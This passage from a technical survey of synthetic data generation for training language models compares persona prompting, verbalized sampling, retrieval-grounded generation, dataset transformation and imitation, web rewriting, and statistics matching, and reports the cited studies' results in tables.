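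Ge and colleagues also generated problems for pairs of very similar personas, using greedy decoding so that any difference came from the personas. The personas in each pair had a similarity of 0.9, while most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. The researchers conclude from this that personas can keep data diverse even at a billion examples. That extrapolates far beyond pairs, and embeddings don't easily distinguish a new problem from an old one with new characters. One of their examples is a geometry problem for a linguist, in which eight people sit evenly spaced around a table to discuss sociolinguistics, but the mathematics would be the same if the problem were written for a chef.

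*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compares two models' responses to 100 creative-writing requests given with no persona, with a detailed persona from Persona Hub, or with only the first clause of that persona, such as "a PR manager". It measures diversity partly by compression ratio, which is how much a file-compression program can shrink the texts. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower ratio means more diversity.

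| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

Human responses scored 2.51. Short personas worked about as well as detailed ones, and for Llama a simple length limit worked better than either. Kambhatla and colleagues also found that two sets of instructions written with personas were more repetitive than two sets written by people, with ratios of 2.84 and 3.20 against 2.47 and 2.58. They measured mainly wording and did not train a student model, so detailed personas may still add content that these measures don't capture. Still, these results suggest that a few hundred job titles might provide much of the benefit of a billion personas.

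### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) increases variety without naming any attributes. The user asks the model for five answers in one response, each with its probability. In a variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 10%, and lowering this threshold makes the answers more varied.

Their explanation for why models need such help starts with the people who rate model answers during training. If raters prefer familiar text, the reward for an answer x is roughly

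r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p_base(x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and p_base is its probability under the base model. Zhang and colleagues fitted this to 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness. They found α to be 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, so raters did favour typical answers. Training a model on such rewards gives

p(x) ∝ p_base(x)^γ · exp(r_true(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

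where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose three equally good metaphors have base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 5, training turns these into about 97%, 3% and 0.01%. The model then gives the first metaphor almost every time. When the request is for a set of answers with probabilities, however, the most typical response is itself a varied set.

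Raters' preferences are probably only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of one model's poems at successive stages of training. Diversity fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, then to 10.8% after training on preferences. Most of the loss therefore happened in the first step, which involves no ratings. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed at around 30% throughout.

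To test the questions as training data, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, and a Qwen model wrote the answers. Three small Qwen student models trained on each set. Before this training, they averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests.

| Prompt for the questions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| One question at a time | 30.6 |
| Five questions at once | 34.3 |
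| Five questions with probabilities | 36.1 |
| The same, over several turns of a conversation | 37.5 |

Training on questions generated one at a time made the students worse than no training. Asking for five at once accounts for 3.7 of the 5.5 points between the first and third rows, and adding probabilities accounts for the rest. The pattern is stronger in human ratings of joke variety, which were 1.83 out of 4 for single jokes, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

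*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds even less benefit from the probabilities. It compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers, on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, verbalized sampling covered slightly more than the plain request, 93.8% compared with 92.4%.

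Listing works because the model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them, but only within one response. Zhang and colleagues found that quality declines when a single response contains too many answers, so a large dataset still requires thousands of separate requests, and the responses can repeat one another. Lists may therefore be more useful for generating attribute values than for generating the texts themselves. For some of its attributes, Privasis has the model list several candidates, and the program picks one at random.

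## Generating examples from real documents

Attribute lists and personas vary the prompt, but the content of each text still comes from the generator's parameters. Another family of methods gives the generator a real document to write from. The documents are unlabelled and needn't resemble the texts the student will classify. For example, the generator can turn a product description into a favourable or an unfavourable review of that product.

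In the notation of attribute control, a document r takes the place of the attribute combination a:

P(x | y) = Σᵣ P(r | y) · P(x | T(y, r))

Here P(r | y) is the share of texts with label y that come from document r. It depends on the collection of documents (the corpus) and the search method. AttrPrompt's attributes gave at most 600 combinations per class for news articles, whereas a corpus can contain millions of existing documents.

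### Why generators repeat famous names

Divekar and Durrett divide the generator's work into *content sourcing* (finding something to write about) and *task inversion* (writing it up to fit the label). In zero-shot generation, the model does both at once and draws its content from whatever it has memorized best.

How well a model remembers something depends on how often its training text mentioned it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of people and things in the public training corpus of the OLMo models. The models' judgments of popularity followed these counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia. Current models also know less about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped subjects by popularity, measured by the number of statements about them in the Wikidata knowledge base. GPT-5.4's recall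 of facts was 0.24 for the least popular group and 0.39 for the most popular.

The two studies didn't generate training data, but they suggest why a model that can review any product keeps writing about the same ones. Giving the model a document determines which product it reviews, and lets it write about products absent from its training data.

### SynthesizRR step by step

SynthesizRR needs a corpus and a small set of real labelled examples, the seeds. Divekar and Durrett used 50 seeds per class, or 100 per class for tasks with only two classes. The procedure is:

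1. Use the text of each seed as a search query. A retrieval model computes embeddings for the seed and for every document, and returns the most similar documents.
2. Keep the documents whose similarity to the seed is between 0.4 and 0.9. Those below 0.4 are probably irrelevant, and those above 0.9 may be copies of the seed.
3. Pair some seeds with one of their two closest documents. Each pair shows the generator a document and a real text that could plausibly have come from it.
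4. Put three of these pairs in a prompt, followed by a new document and an instruction to write a text from it that fits the label of the seed that found it.
5. Store the new text with that label, and train the student on the results.

One seed can lead to many texts. For AG News, 200 seeds produced 8,000 texts, or 40 each.

In one task, the student sorts reviews into 23 product categories. A seed from the "electronics" category retrieved the description of a laptop microphone with a right-angled shape, a flat frequency response and a plug for a 1/8-inch input. The prompt asked for a short review that used these details and contained a few minor typos. The generator, Llama-2 13B, mentioned all three details and added that the microphone had worked well for two months but distorted the sound when the reviewer moved around. The generator had to invent this experience because a product description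 could not supply it.

Without a document, the same generator wrote in a review that an external drive was "fast and does everything I need it to", which would fit almost any device.

### Retrieval without rewriting

If the corpus already contains texts of the right kind, they don't need to be rewritten. *ReGen* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) searches a corpus of news, Wikipedia articles and reviews with a short phrase for each class, such as "It was great" for positive reviews. It trains a classifier on the 100 closest documents per class, then searches twice more with the retrieved documents added to the query. The longer queries find texts that the class name alone would miss, since a search for "sports" doesn't find texts about every sport. ReGen discards a document if the previous round's classifier assigns it to a different class from the query that found it.

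Models trained on ReGen's data averaged 83.0 on nine tasks, compared with 79.6 for a method that searches with fixed word patterns and 73.9 for SuperGen, which generates its texts. Almost all of the advantage over SuperGen came from the four topic tasks (76.6 against 59.7), while scores on the five sentiment tasks were close (89.3 against 88.1). SuperGen's generator was small by current standards, so a newer one would probably narrow the gap. On IMDb and AG News, training on ReGen's data worked about as well as training on 128 to 256 labelled documents per class.

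ReGen is closer to machine labelling than to generation, because it retrieves real texts from a corpus. It can't invent facts or write in an unnatural style, but it also can't supply a kind of text that the corpus lacks. For example, it couldn't find favourable reviews if the corpus contained only product descriptions.

### Results on six tasks

Divekar and Durrett tested SynthesizRR on six classification tasks: the topic of news summaries (AG News), the topic of Indian headlines, political bias in news articles, the category of product reviews, their sentiment, and whether a question about a product is a joke. Llama-2 13B generated 2,000 to 8,000 texts per task, using corpora of 0.9 to 30 million news articles or product descriptions. The student model trained on these texts was DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 435 million parameters. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

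| Training data | AG News | Headlines | Bias | Category | Sentiment | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation, no examples in the prompt | 69.5 | 32.1 | 72.6 | 62.4 | 81.0 | 74.4 | 65.32 |
| Retrieval, no examples in the prompt | 83.5 | 74.4 | 69.8 | 68.9 | 84.7 | 82.5 | 77.32 |
| Few-shot generation, 32 seeds in the prompt | 84.2 | 73.7 | 74.5 | 68.6 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 80.05 |
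| Retrieval, three pairs in the prompt | 83.0 | 73.3 | 78.5 | 72.4 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 81.38 |
| Seeds alone | 83.9 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 71.7 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 80.25 |
| Gold data | 91.0 | 82.5 | 93.2 | 81.5 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 89.43 |

Few-shot generation is a strong baseline. Putting 32 seed examples in the prompt raised the average by almost 15 points without any corpus or search, and retrieval added only 1.33 more. Choosing the examples carefully may help further. *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) picked varied real radiology reports for the prompt, and people could not tell the resulting reports from real ones, although they could with zero-shot reports.

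However, a student trained on the seeds alone scored 80.25%, slightly more than with few-shot generation and only 1.13 points less than with retrieval. Gold data would have added 9.18 points to the seeds' score, so retrieval's thousands of generated texts closed about an eighth of that gap. With Claude Instant as the generator, retrieval averaged 78.16%, which is lower than the score from the seeds alone.

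The benefit also varied by task. Retrieval beat the seeds by 5 to 6 points on headlines and humour, made less than a point of difference on three other tasks, and did 4 points worse on bias. The bias result is uncertain because 4 points is only two or three articles in a test set of 65.

Anyone with a few hundred labelled examples should train a student model on them before generating anything, because one generation method can clearly beat another even when neither produces better training data than those examples.

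### Adding the seeds to the training data

No row in the table combines the seeds with the generated texts, though most users would. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested such mixtures on eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. They gave GPT-3.5 a real passage and a few human-written examples, and it generated a claim or question about the passage. They then replaced more and more of the human-written training examples with generated ones, keeping the size of the training set fixed.

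Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones usually lowered the student's performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human examples instead of none reliably improved the student. The generated questions and claims were about as varied as the human ones, or more so, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the drop in performance.

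Ashok and May also estimated how many generated examples would help as much as 200 additional human ones. The average was about 17,700 for WANLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. At that rate, human examples are better value unless each costs more than about 88 times as much as a generated one. For FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, the average was about 1,200. These figures are very rough, because they depend on a curve fitted to the results, and for one dataset the estimate exceeded 280,000.

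### What the "zero-shot" comparison hides

Retrieval's largest gain in the results table is 12 points over plain generation, when neither method has examples in the prompt. Divekar and Durrett call both conditions zero-shot but acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Retrieval used every seed as a search query, so real examples determined which documents went with which label, while plain generation had no real examples.

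In another version, the generator wrote the seeds itself, with no human examples. Student models trained on its data averaged 68.1%, and the gain over plain generation shrank from 12 points to 2.8. That gain came mainly from headlines, where accuracy rose from 32.1% to 60.5%. On four of the other five tasks, retrieval did worse than plain generation.

Giving the generator five real examples per class to imitate when writing the seeds raised the average to 74.3%, which recovered much of the loss. Retrieval may be most useful in this setting, because five examples per class are probably too few to train a good student directly, though the experiment didn't test that baseline.

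### More names and more realistic text

Retrieval made the texts more specific. The table shows the number of different names in 8,000 reviews from the category task. Weighted recall is the share of name mentions in the gold reviews whose names also appear in the generated reviews.

| Reviews | Organisations | People | Entity recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3,943 | 3,952 | – | – |
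| Few-shot generation | 480 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Retrieval, three pairs in the prompt | 2,718 | 1,528 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Retrieval produced more than five times as many organisation names as few-shot generation and more than doubled entity recall, but the generated text still lacked 88% of the names in the gold reviews. A corpus of product descriptions supplies the names of products and makers, but reviewers also mention their relatives, other shops and things they owned before.

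Retrieval also made the texts more similar to real ones. With examples in the prompt, the average MAUVE score over the six tasks rose from 66 out of 100 for few-shot generation to 84 for retrieval. Divekar and Durrett attribute this to the specific details, since the search does not explicitly match the texts to the gold distribution. Without examples, the improvement was smaller and less consistent. The score rose from 57 to 90 on AG News but fell slightly on the category task.

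These gains did little for the students. An 18-point rise in MAUVE came with a rise of 1.33 points in accuracy.

### When the document doesn't fit the label

The method assumes that the corpus contains relevant documents. To test this, Divekar and Durrett picked articles at random from the same news corpus instead of searching for them. On AG News, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 35.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On political bias, accuracy stayed at 78.8%.

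The difference depends on whether the label describes content or style. Llama-2 can rewrite almost any news article in a mocking, partisan tone, but it can't turn an article about an earthquake into a sports summary without abandoning the article, so random articles are useless for teaching topics. The usual measures barely reflected this problem. The useless AG News texts had slightly better Self-BLEU and entity entropy than the useful ones, and still scored 83 on MAUVE, compared with 93 for the useful texts.

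The relevance of the corpus seems to matter more than its size. Using articles from countries outside the United States and Europe lowered accuracy by only about a point on AG News but by almost 7 points on political bias. A corpus of 42,000 film plots was enough to generate usable film reviews.

A search can also return unsuitable documents. For one seed review of camera equipment, it returned a document about a wiring harness for a car's ignition system. Llama-2 wrote a sensible review of the harness, but SynthesizRR stored it as a camera review. To show how often such mismatches occur, the table gives the percentage of generated texts that a classifier trained on gold data assigned to their stored label.

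| Task | Few-shot generation | Retrieval, three pairs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.4 | 86.9 |
| Headlines | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| Category | 88.1 | 72.1 |
| Sentiment | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Bias | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| Humour | 71.7 | 90.7 |

Retrieval made labels less reliable on the three tasks where the label describes the text's subject. It made them more reliable on the humour and bias tasks, perhaps because it is easier to joke about a particular product than about products in general.

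A disagreement is not always an error, since the classifier agreed with only 84.8% of the labels on real reviews in the category task. Few-shot generation's higher agreement, 88.1%, suggests that its texts are too easy. Retrieval's 72.1% is well below the figure for real reviews, so the harness is unlikely to be the only mistake. Even with these errors, the student trained on retrieval texts did better on this task than the one trained on few-shot texts (72.4% against 68.6%).

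Divekar and Durrett also removed the 17% of texts with the lowest variability, meaning those on which the student's confidence changed least during training. This raised the accuracy of students trained on retrieval data by 1.9 to 2.7 points on the three subject tasks, to about 2 to 9 points above that of students trained on the seeds alone. So filtering may be what makes retrieval worthwhile when seeds are available.

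The texts can also contain factual errors, either because the document is wrong or because the generator adds something. Given an article about the badminton player P. V. Sindhu, Llama-2 wrote a headline calling her 15, an age that is nowhere in the article. This does no harm to a student model that only has to recognise sports headlines, but one that learns facts from its training data could learn the wrong age.

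### Questions and instructions from documents

Much of the recent work on documents trains students that do need to learn the facts in them. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the contents of 200 SQuAD passages so that it could answer questions about them without seeing them. They used seven fixed prompts to generate different treatments of each passage, including a teacher's explanation, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and questions with answers. The generator and the student were both Qwen2.5-7B, so the student could not be learning from a more capable model.

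| Training data | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3 |
| Texts from SEAL, a generator trained on feedback from the student | 74.2 |
| Rephrased passages | 86.9 |
| Generated questions and answers | 89.6 |
| All seven prompts | 91.3 |
| None, but with the passage supplied at test time | 91.4 |

The student did almost as well from memory as it would have with the passage in front of it. This took about 120 million tokens of generated text, or 4,000 times the length of the passages. Ordinary questions and answers came within 2 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on the choice of prompts. The prompts mattered more on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about much longer texts. There, a Llama student's accuracy rose from 39.3% to 52.3% with generated questions and answers, and to 57.0% with all seven prompts.

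SEAL's result also suggests a risk of using feedback. SEAL beat the seven prompts when each method produced only a few texts per passage, but its texts were so repetitive that generating more soon stopped helping.

Documents can also supply the answers for general instruction data. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks, such as a request to compare two unnamed things. A search matches each web document with suitable templates. A small model then fills in the blanks and answers the request, taking at least 80% of the answer word for word from the document, and a judge model removes the weaker pairs. The generator invents very little, because the task comes from a user and the content from a web page.

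Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. On MixEval, a collection of questions from many tests, the model trained on FineInstructions scored 33.0%. A model trained on the same web documents in their original form scored 24.0%, and one trained on question-and-answer data made from them without user templates scored 27.1%. The comparison with the question-and-answer model is fairer, because a model trained only on web pages has not been trained to answer questions. Developers would normally add such training before release, which would probably reduce its 9-point deficit.

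In a third approach, one model is both the generator and the student, and it sees the document only when generating. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a question whose answer is in a document, then tries to answer it several times without the document. The reward for a question is highest when half of the attempts succeed, so the questions get harder as the model improves. After training with 20,000 documents, Qwen3-4B's average on mathematics and general reasoning tests rose from 35.8% to 44.9%, a larger gain than with a method in which the model invents questions from memory.

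Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a model can't keep improving by training on questions it writes from memory. First, nothing corrects its factual errors, so they build up from round to round. Second, the model learns little from questions it writes and answers using the same knowledge, so the questions become simpler and more repetitive.

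## Transforming and imitating existing datasets

SynthesizRR and similar methods start from plain, unlabelled documents. Public websites also hold many thousands of finished datasets, with inputs, answers and other columns. These rarely fit a new task exactly, but a generator can use them in three ways. It can transform the rows, for example by turning programming problems and their solutions into questions about what a program does. It can imitate the dataset by writing new items of the same kind. It can also work without access to any rows and match only summary statistics, such as the share of customers in each age group.

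Transforming a dataset keeps much of each row's content, along with any errors or private details. Imitating a dataset keeps mainly its format, style and range of subjects, and matching its statistics keeps only the totals.

### Retrieving one dataset and generating another

Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt2Model*, built a system that turns a task description into a small trained model:

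1. Search the descriptions of datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The user picks one of the 25 closest matches, or none, and identifies the input and output columns.
2. Have GPT-3.5 generate more examples for the task. Each prompt includes some of the earlier ones, which cut the number of duplicates in a sample of 200 from 120 to 25.
3. Search for a suitable small pre-trained model in the same way.
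4. Train it on the retrieved and generated examples together.

On SQuAD, the resulting 250-million-parameter student matched the human answer exactly on 61.5% of questions, compared with 42.1% for GPT-3.5 itself. The system failed at writing Python code from Japanese requests, where the student scored 13.1 and GPT-3.5 scored 37.3. The generated requests were repetitive, and the small models the system found had learned either several languages or code, but not both.

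Viswanathan and colleagues also compared the sources of data on SQuAD, after removing SQuAD itself from the search.

| Training data | Examples | Exact match (%) | Approximate cost (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest retrieved dataset | 3,000 | 56.79 | 0 |
| Generated | 3,000 | 44.20 | 5 |
| Both | 6,000 | 61.46 | 5 |
| SQuAD's own training examples | 3,000 | 61.64 | 540 |

The retrieved dataset was the Children's Book Test, in which the reader fills in a missing word in a story. Although it was made for a different task, it trained a better student model than examples generated for the target task. Combining the retrieved and generated examples nearly matched human annotation at less than 1% of the cost, though with twice as many examples.

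### Rewriting every row for a new task

Prompt2Model uses retrieved rows as they are. DataTune, from Gandhi, Gala and colleagues (2024), in *Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets*, converts them first:

1. Search more than 75,000 datasets by description and keep 25 candidates.
2. Have GPT-4 Turbo choose the best one after seeing the columns and some sample rows. For multiple-choice mathematics, two datasets may have equally suitable descriptions, but the columns show which one has answer options.
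3. Have the model write a fuller description of the task and select the useful columns.
4. Have it write a step-by-step plan for converting a row.
5. Have GPT-3.5 apply the plan to every row, dropping rows that don't suit the task.
6. If too few rows remain, repeat with the next dataset, using up to four.

In one task, the student must choose the correct English description of a piece of Python code. DataTune found a dataset of programming problems with solutions but no descriptions. Its plan was to take the code from the "solutions" column, work out what it does, and write one correct description and several plausible wrong ones. The code and the options became the input, and the correct option became the answer. The method is close to machine labelling because GPT-3.5 supplies the label for code taken from the dataset.

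Gandhi and colleagues tested DataTune on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests meant to be hard for language models. The student model was Mistral-7B. A score of 0 means chance performance and 100 means expert human performance.

| Training data | Examples | Average | Code | Cause and effect | Implied answers | Mathematics | Russian medical | Times of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
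| None (few-shot prompting) | 0 | 29.8 | 62.3 | 37.2 | 39.0 | 2.9 | 39.8 | −2.5 |
| Retrieved, untransformed | 3,000 | 25.2 | 62.3 | 52.9 | 39.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| Generated | 3,000 | 33.3 | 60.8 | 37.2 | 41.9 | 3.8 | 54.0 | 2.0 |
| DataTune | 3,000 | 36.2 | 71.2 | 56.9 | 41.9 | 1.3 | 48.0 | −2.1 |
| Prompt2Model | 6,000 | 40.0 | 73.4 | 33.8 | 44.0 | 4.7 | 86.0 | −2.0 |
| DataTune and generated | 6,000 | 44.5 | 84.5 | 41.2 | 48.0 | 8.1 | 68.0 | 16.9 |

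On average, training on DataTune's data beat few-shot prompting by 6.4 points, training on generated data by 2.9 and training on untransformed rows by 11. The lead over generated data comes entirely from the code and cause-and-effect tasks. DataTune tied on one other task and did worse on three.

Combining DataTune with generated data worked best. The fairest comparison is with Prompt2Model, which also used 6,000 examples and scored 4.5 points lower. The paper's text gives this gap as 8.3 points, but that is the combination's lead over DataTune alone. Some of that lead may come from having twice as many examples as DataTune alone, since no student trained on 6,000 examples of a single kind.

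Transformed and generated data seem to complement each other. On three of the five tasks examined, more than half the generated examples were near-duplicates, and transformation almost eliminated these duplicates. GPT-3.5 also rated the transformed examples as harder, yet they were no less accurate. When Gandhi and colleagues checked 300 code examples of each kind by hand, 88% of the transformed ones and 86.6% of the generated ones had correct labels.

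Transformation failed on the Russian medical questions because the plan included translating the Russian source rows into English but not translating the results back, so the student trained in English instead of Russian. The same plan applies to every row, so one omission can spoil a whole dataset, though anyone who read a few rows would notice this one. The other failure was on the task about when events could have happened. The transformed examples were nearly identical to one another, and the student still performed at chance level.

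### Test questions in the source data

A search of public datasets can return the test set itself, or a dataset built from the same exam. Viswanathan and colleagues removed SQuAD by name, which would not remove every adapted copy, but the dataset they used came from children's books and is unlikely to overlap with SQuAD's passages. Gandhi and colleagues don't describe a similar check for DataTune. Leakage can't have helped much on the tasks where models trained on DataTune's data remained near chance, but it could have contributed to the gains on the others.

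Rewriting makes leaked test questions harder to find. The usual check searches for sequences of words that the training data share with a test, and a paraphrased question may share none. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* applies a check of this kind to rewritten web pages and reports 735 contaminated documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the original pages. Rewriting therefore didn't add copied test questions, but some of the decrease may come from questions that were only reworded. A test written after the source data were collected avoids the problem.

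### Rewriting the web

The largest projects of this kind transform unlabeled web pages into text for pretraining. The generator might rewrite a page as encyclopedia prose or as questions and answers.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* describes experiments with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on the originals. Models trained on a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. The researchers also had the generator write textbook chapters using only keywords or outlines from web pages. Training on these chapters alone was notably worse than training on web text, so giving the generator a full page seems to help.

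The rewriting instruction also matters. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* trained student models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, and the table gives their average scores on 12 tests. Models trained only on the original pages scored 11.82, and those trained on DCLM, the best of the existing datasets tested, scored 13.77.

| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
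|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of common questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding original text helped in every case, though hardly at all with mathematics problems. In a later sweep, results were best with 60% to 80% rewritten text, about twice the share that *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* recommends. The two studies used different source pages and measured success differently, so neither figure is a general rule.

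Part of the gain may come from making the training text look like the tests. Tables with questions raised the SQuAD score by 18.7 points over DCLM but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 9.25 to 7.66.

The same experiments show that a generator can follow its instructions but produce texts that are too similar. When asked for mathematics problems, a Qwen 3 model always produced the required problem and solution, but 7,619 of 10,000 texts began with "Problem:". SmolLM2, a small open model, gave complete solutions only 68% of the time but opened its texts in 1,897 different ways. Across the four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's texts scored an average of 16.55, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen's. Variety may not be the only reason, because SmolLM2 had been trained partly on rewriting tasks.

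Rewriting seems to make badly written pages more useful for training. Student models trained on low-quality pages scored 8.83 on average, while those trained on half rewritten low-quality pages and half original high-quality pages scored 12.99, more than those trained on high-quality pages alone. When the original half was also low-quality, the score was only 9.63. Errors in the source are still a concern with any transformation. These averages are weak evidence about false statements, and a rewriter that keeps a page's content will probably keep its mistakes.

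*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that students trained on its rewritten text outscored those trained on an earlier synthetic collection by 3.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. The benefit therefore persisted in larger students, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

The benefit of rewriting the same page repeatedly eventually levels off. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, 300-million-parameter student models trained on 200 million tokens of web text plus rewritten versions. With 32 versions of each page, they predicted unseen web pages as well as if they had trained on 1.48 times as much real text, but the gains had levelled off by then. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. Splitting the page into parts and inserting generated explanations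 of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

The student models became better at predicting real pages, not only rewritten ones, which partly answers the objection that reworking old text can't teach a student anything new. However, the generator was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on far more text than the students, and some of its knowledge may have passed to them.

### Writing new items like the old ones

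Imitation starts from examples of the right task and asks for more. DataGen, from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *DataGen*, combines several techniques from other families:

1. Group the existing examples by their embeddings and put one from each group in the prompt, so that the generator sees varied models.
2. Add attributes, chosen by the user or extracted from the examples by a language model.
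3. Have the generator review each new item and rewrite it if it finds a fault.
4. For mathematics, have it write a program that solves the problem. If the program's result differs from the stated answer, the result replaces the answer.
5. For factual items, look up the main terms in Wikipedia and correct any errors.
6. Remove near-duplicates.

Huang and colleagues imitated four well-known tests, including GSM8K and MMLU, and measured diversity with a score based on distances between embeddings. On three of the tests, the diversity of the new items was within 3% of the originals, and on HellaSwag it was 8% lower. Attributes raised the diversity score from 0.695 to 0.735, and removing near-duplicates raised it to 0.743. In a separate trial, changing the temperature from 0 to 1 raised the score from 0.683 to 0.721, almost as much as the attributes did.

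The program check had a much larger effect. It raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 44% to 88% or 92% (the paper gives both figures). The Wikipedia check corrected 4.2% of items and raised the cost per item from about 4 cents to 19 cents, an added cost of roughly $3.60 for each item corrected.

The remaining errors matter when the new items are used as a test. Llama 3 70B solved 89.0% of the original GSM8K problems, 68.9% of GPT-4's imitations and 44.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. Huang and colleagues suspect that models have overfitted to the original problems. Wrong answers in the new tests could also explain part of the drop, since a perfect solver would score only about 90% if a tenth of the stored answers were wrong. Some of the questions were also faulty, and a program cannot fix those that are unclear.

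Huang and colleagues found that only 3.8% of names overlapped between the generated and original items, which they take as a sign of new knowledge. However, a name can also change when an old problem is reused with a different character, and the embeddings of the generated items fell within the range of the originals. Training on the new items generally improved student models on ten datasets, with smaller gains on tasks that required many facts. Llama-2-7B got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Imitation seems better suited to teaching a format or a way of reasoning than to teaching facts, although these models had only about 200 extra examples to learn from.

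### Criteria taken from good examples

A few examples in a prompt show the generator what to imitate but not what makes them good. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe what makes them good. They started from LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen instructions with answers. For each pair, GPT-4o mini described the strengths of the instruction, the subjects and skills it involved, and the strengths and weaknesses of the answer. It then used the comments on the original instruction to write new instructions, answered them, and revised those answers using whichever comments on the original answer still applied.

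The more common approach is to comment on every new answer separately, which for 10,000 new pairs would take 11,000 rounds of comments instead of 1,000. The table gives the win rates of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tests of instruction following, with those on the first test adjusted for length.

| Further training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.90 | 21.3 |
| The LIMA examples alone | 32.45 | 29.2 |
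| New instructions, unrevised answers | 38.99 | 29.8 |
| Answers revised with separate comments | 42.92 | 30.8 |
| Answers revised with comments on the LIMA examples | 43.96 | 35.9 |

Reusing the comments from the original examples worked at least as well as writing new ones. The one-point advantage on AlpacaEval is smaller than the standard error, but the advantage on Arena-Hard is five points. The experiment doesn't show how much the comments on instructions contributed, because no student trained on new instructions written from the LIMA examples without comments. GPT-4 Turbo judged both tests, and it may favour students that learned from a related model.

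The dataset cost less than $20, not counting the work that went into LIMA. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that the new data depend on the quality of the originals, that generated data may amplify existing biases, and that new items must eventually become repetitive. They did not test how many new pairs 1,000 originals can yield before this happens.

### Matching only the totals

Sometimes the individual records are unavailable, but their totals are public, as with a census. In Tang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSynthor*, the generator receives only such totals and creates records that add up to them:

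1. Have the model suggest which variables depend on one another, such as the origin, destination and time of a trip.
2. Compare the totals of the records generated so far with the targets.
3. Have the model propose groups of records that would reduce the differences, and how many of each to add. One proposal might be 50 shopping trips by public transport from Brooklyn to Times Square between 6 and 9 a.m.
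4. Create those records and return to step 2.

Suppose 30% of real trips are by bicycle, but only 100 of the first 1,000 generated trips are. Adding 286 bicycle trips would bring the share to 386 out of 1,286, or 30%. The model has to use its knowledge of the world to make the rest of each record plausible, for example by avoiding 80-kilometre bicycle trips to lunch.

Tang and colleagues tested LLMSynthor on 2,000 artificial shopping records, using GPT-4.1 nano. Most of the rival methods learned from the full records, while LLMSynthor had only totals and tables of related variables. Its prices were still the closest to those in the original records, with an average distance of 12.8, compared with 54.6 for the next best method. The test favours LLMSynthor, because its tables covered exactly the groups of variables that were made to depend on one another when the data was created. Ordinary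 prompting with a language model produced individually plausible records, but their average price distance was 280.

In a test on census data for about 15,000 households in South Carolina, 13.3% of the households LLMSynthor generated broke basic rules, for example by including a member whose age didn't fit their employment status. The figure was 58% to 97% for three specialised methods.

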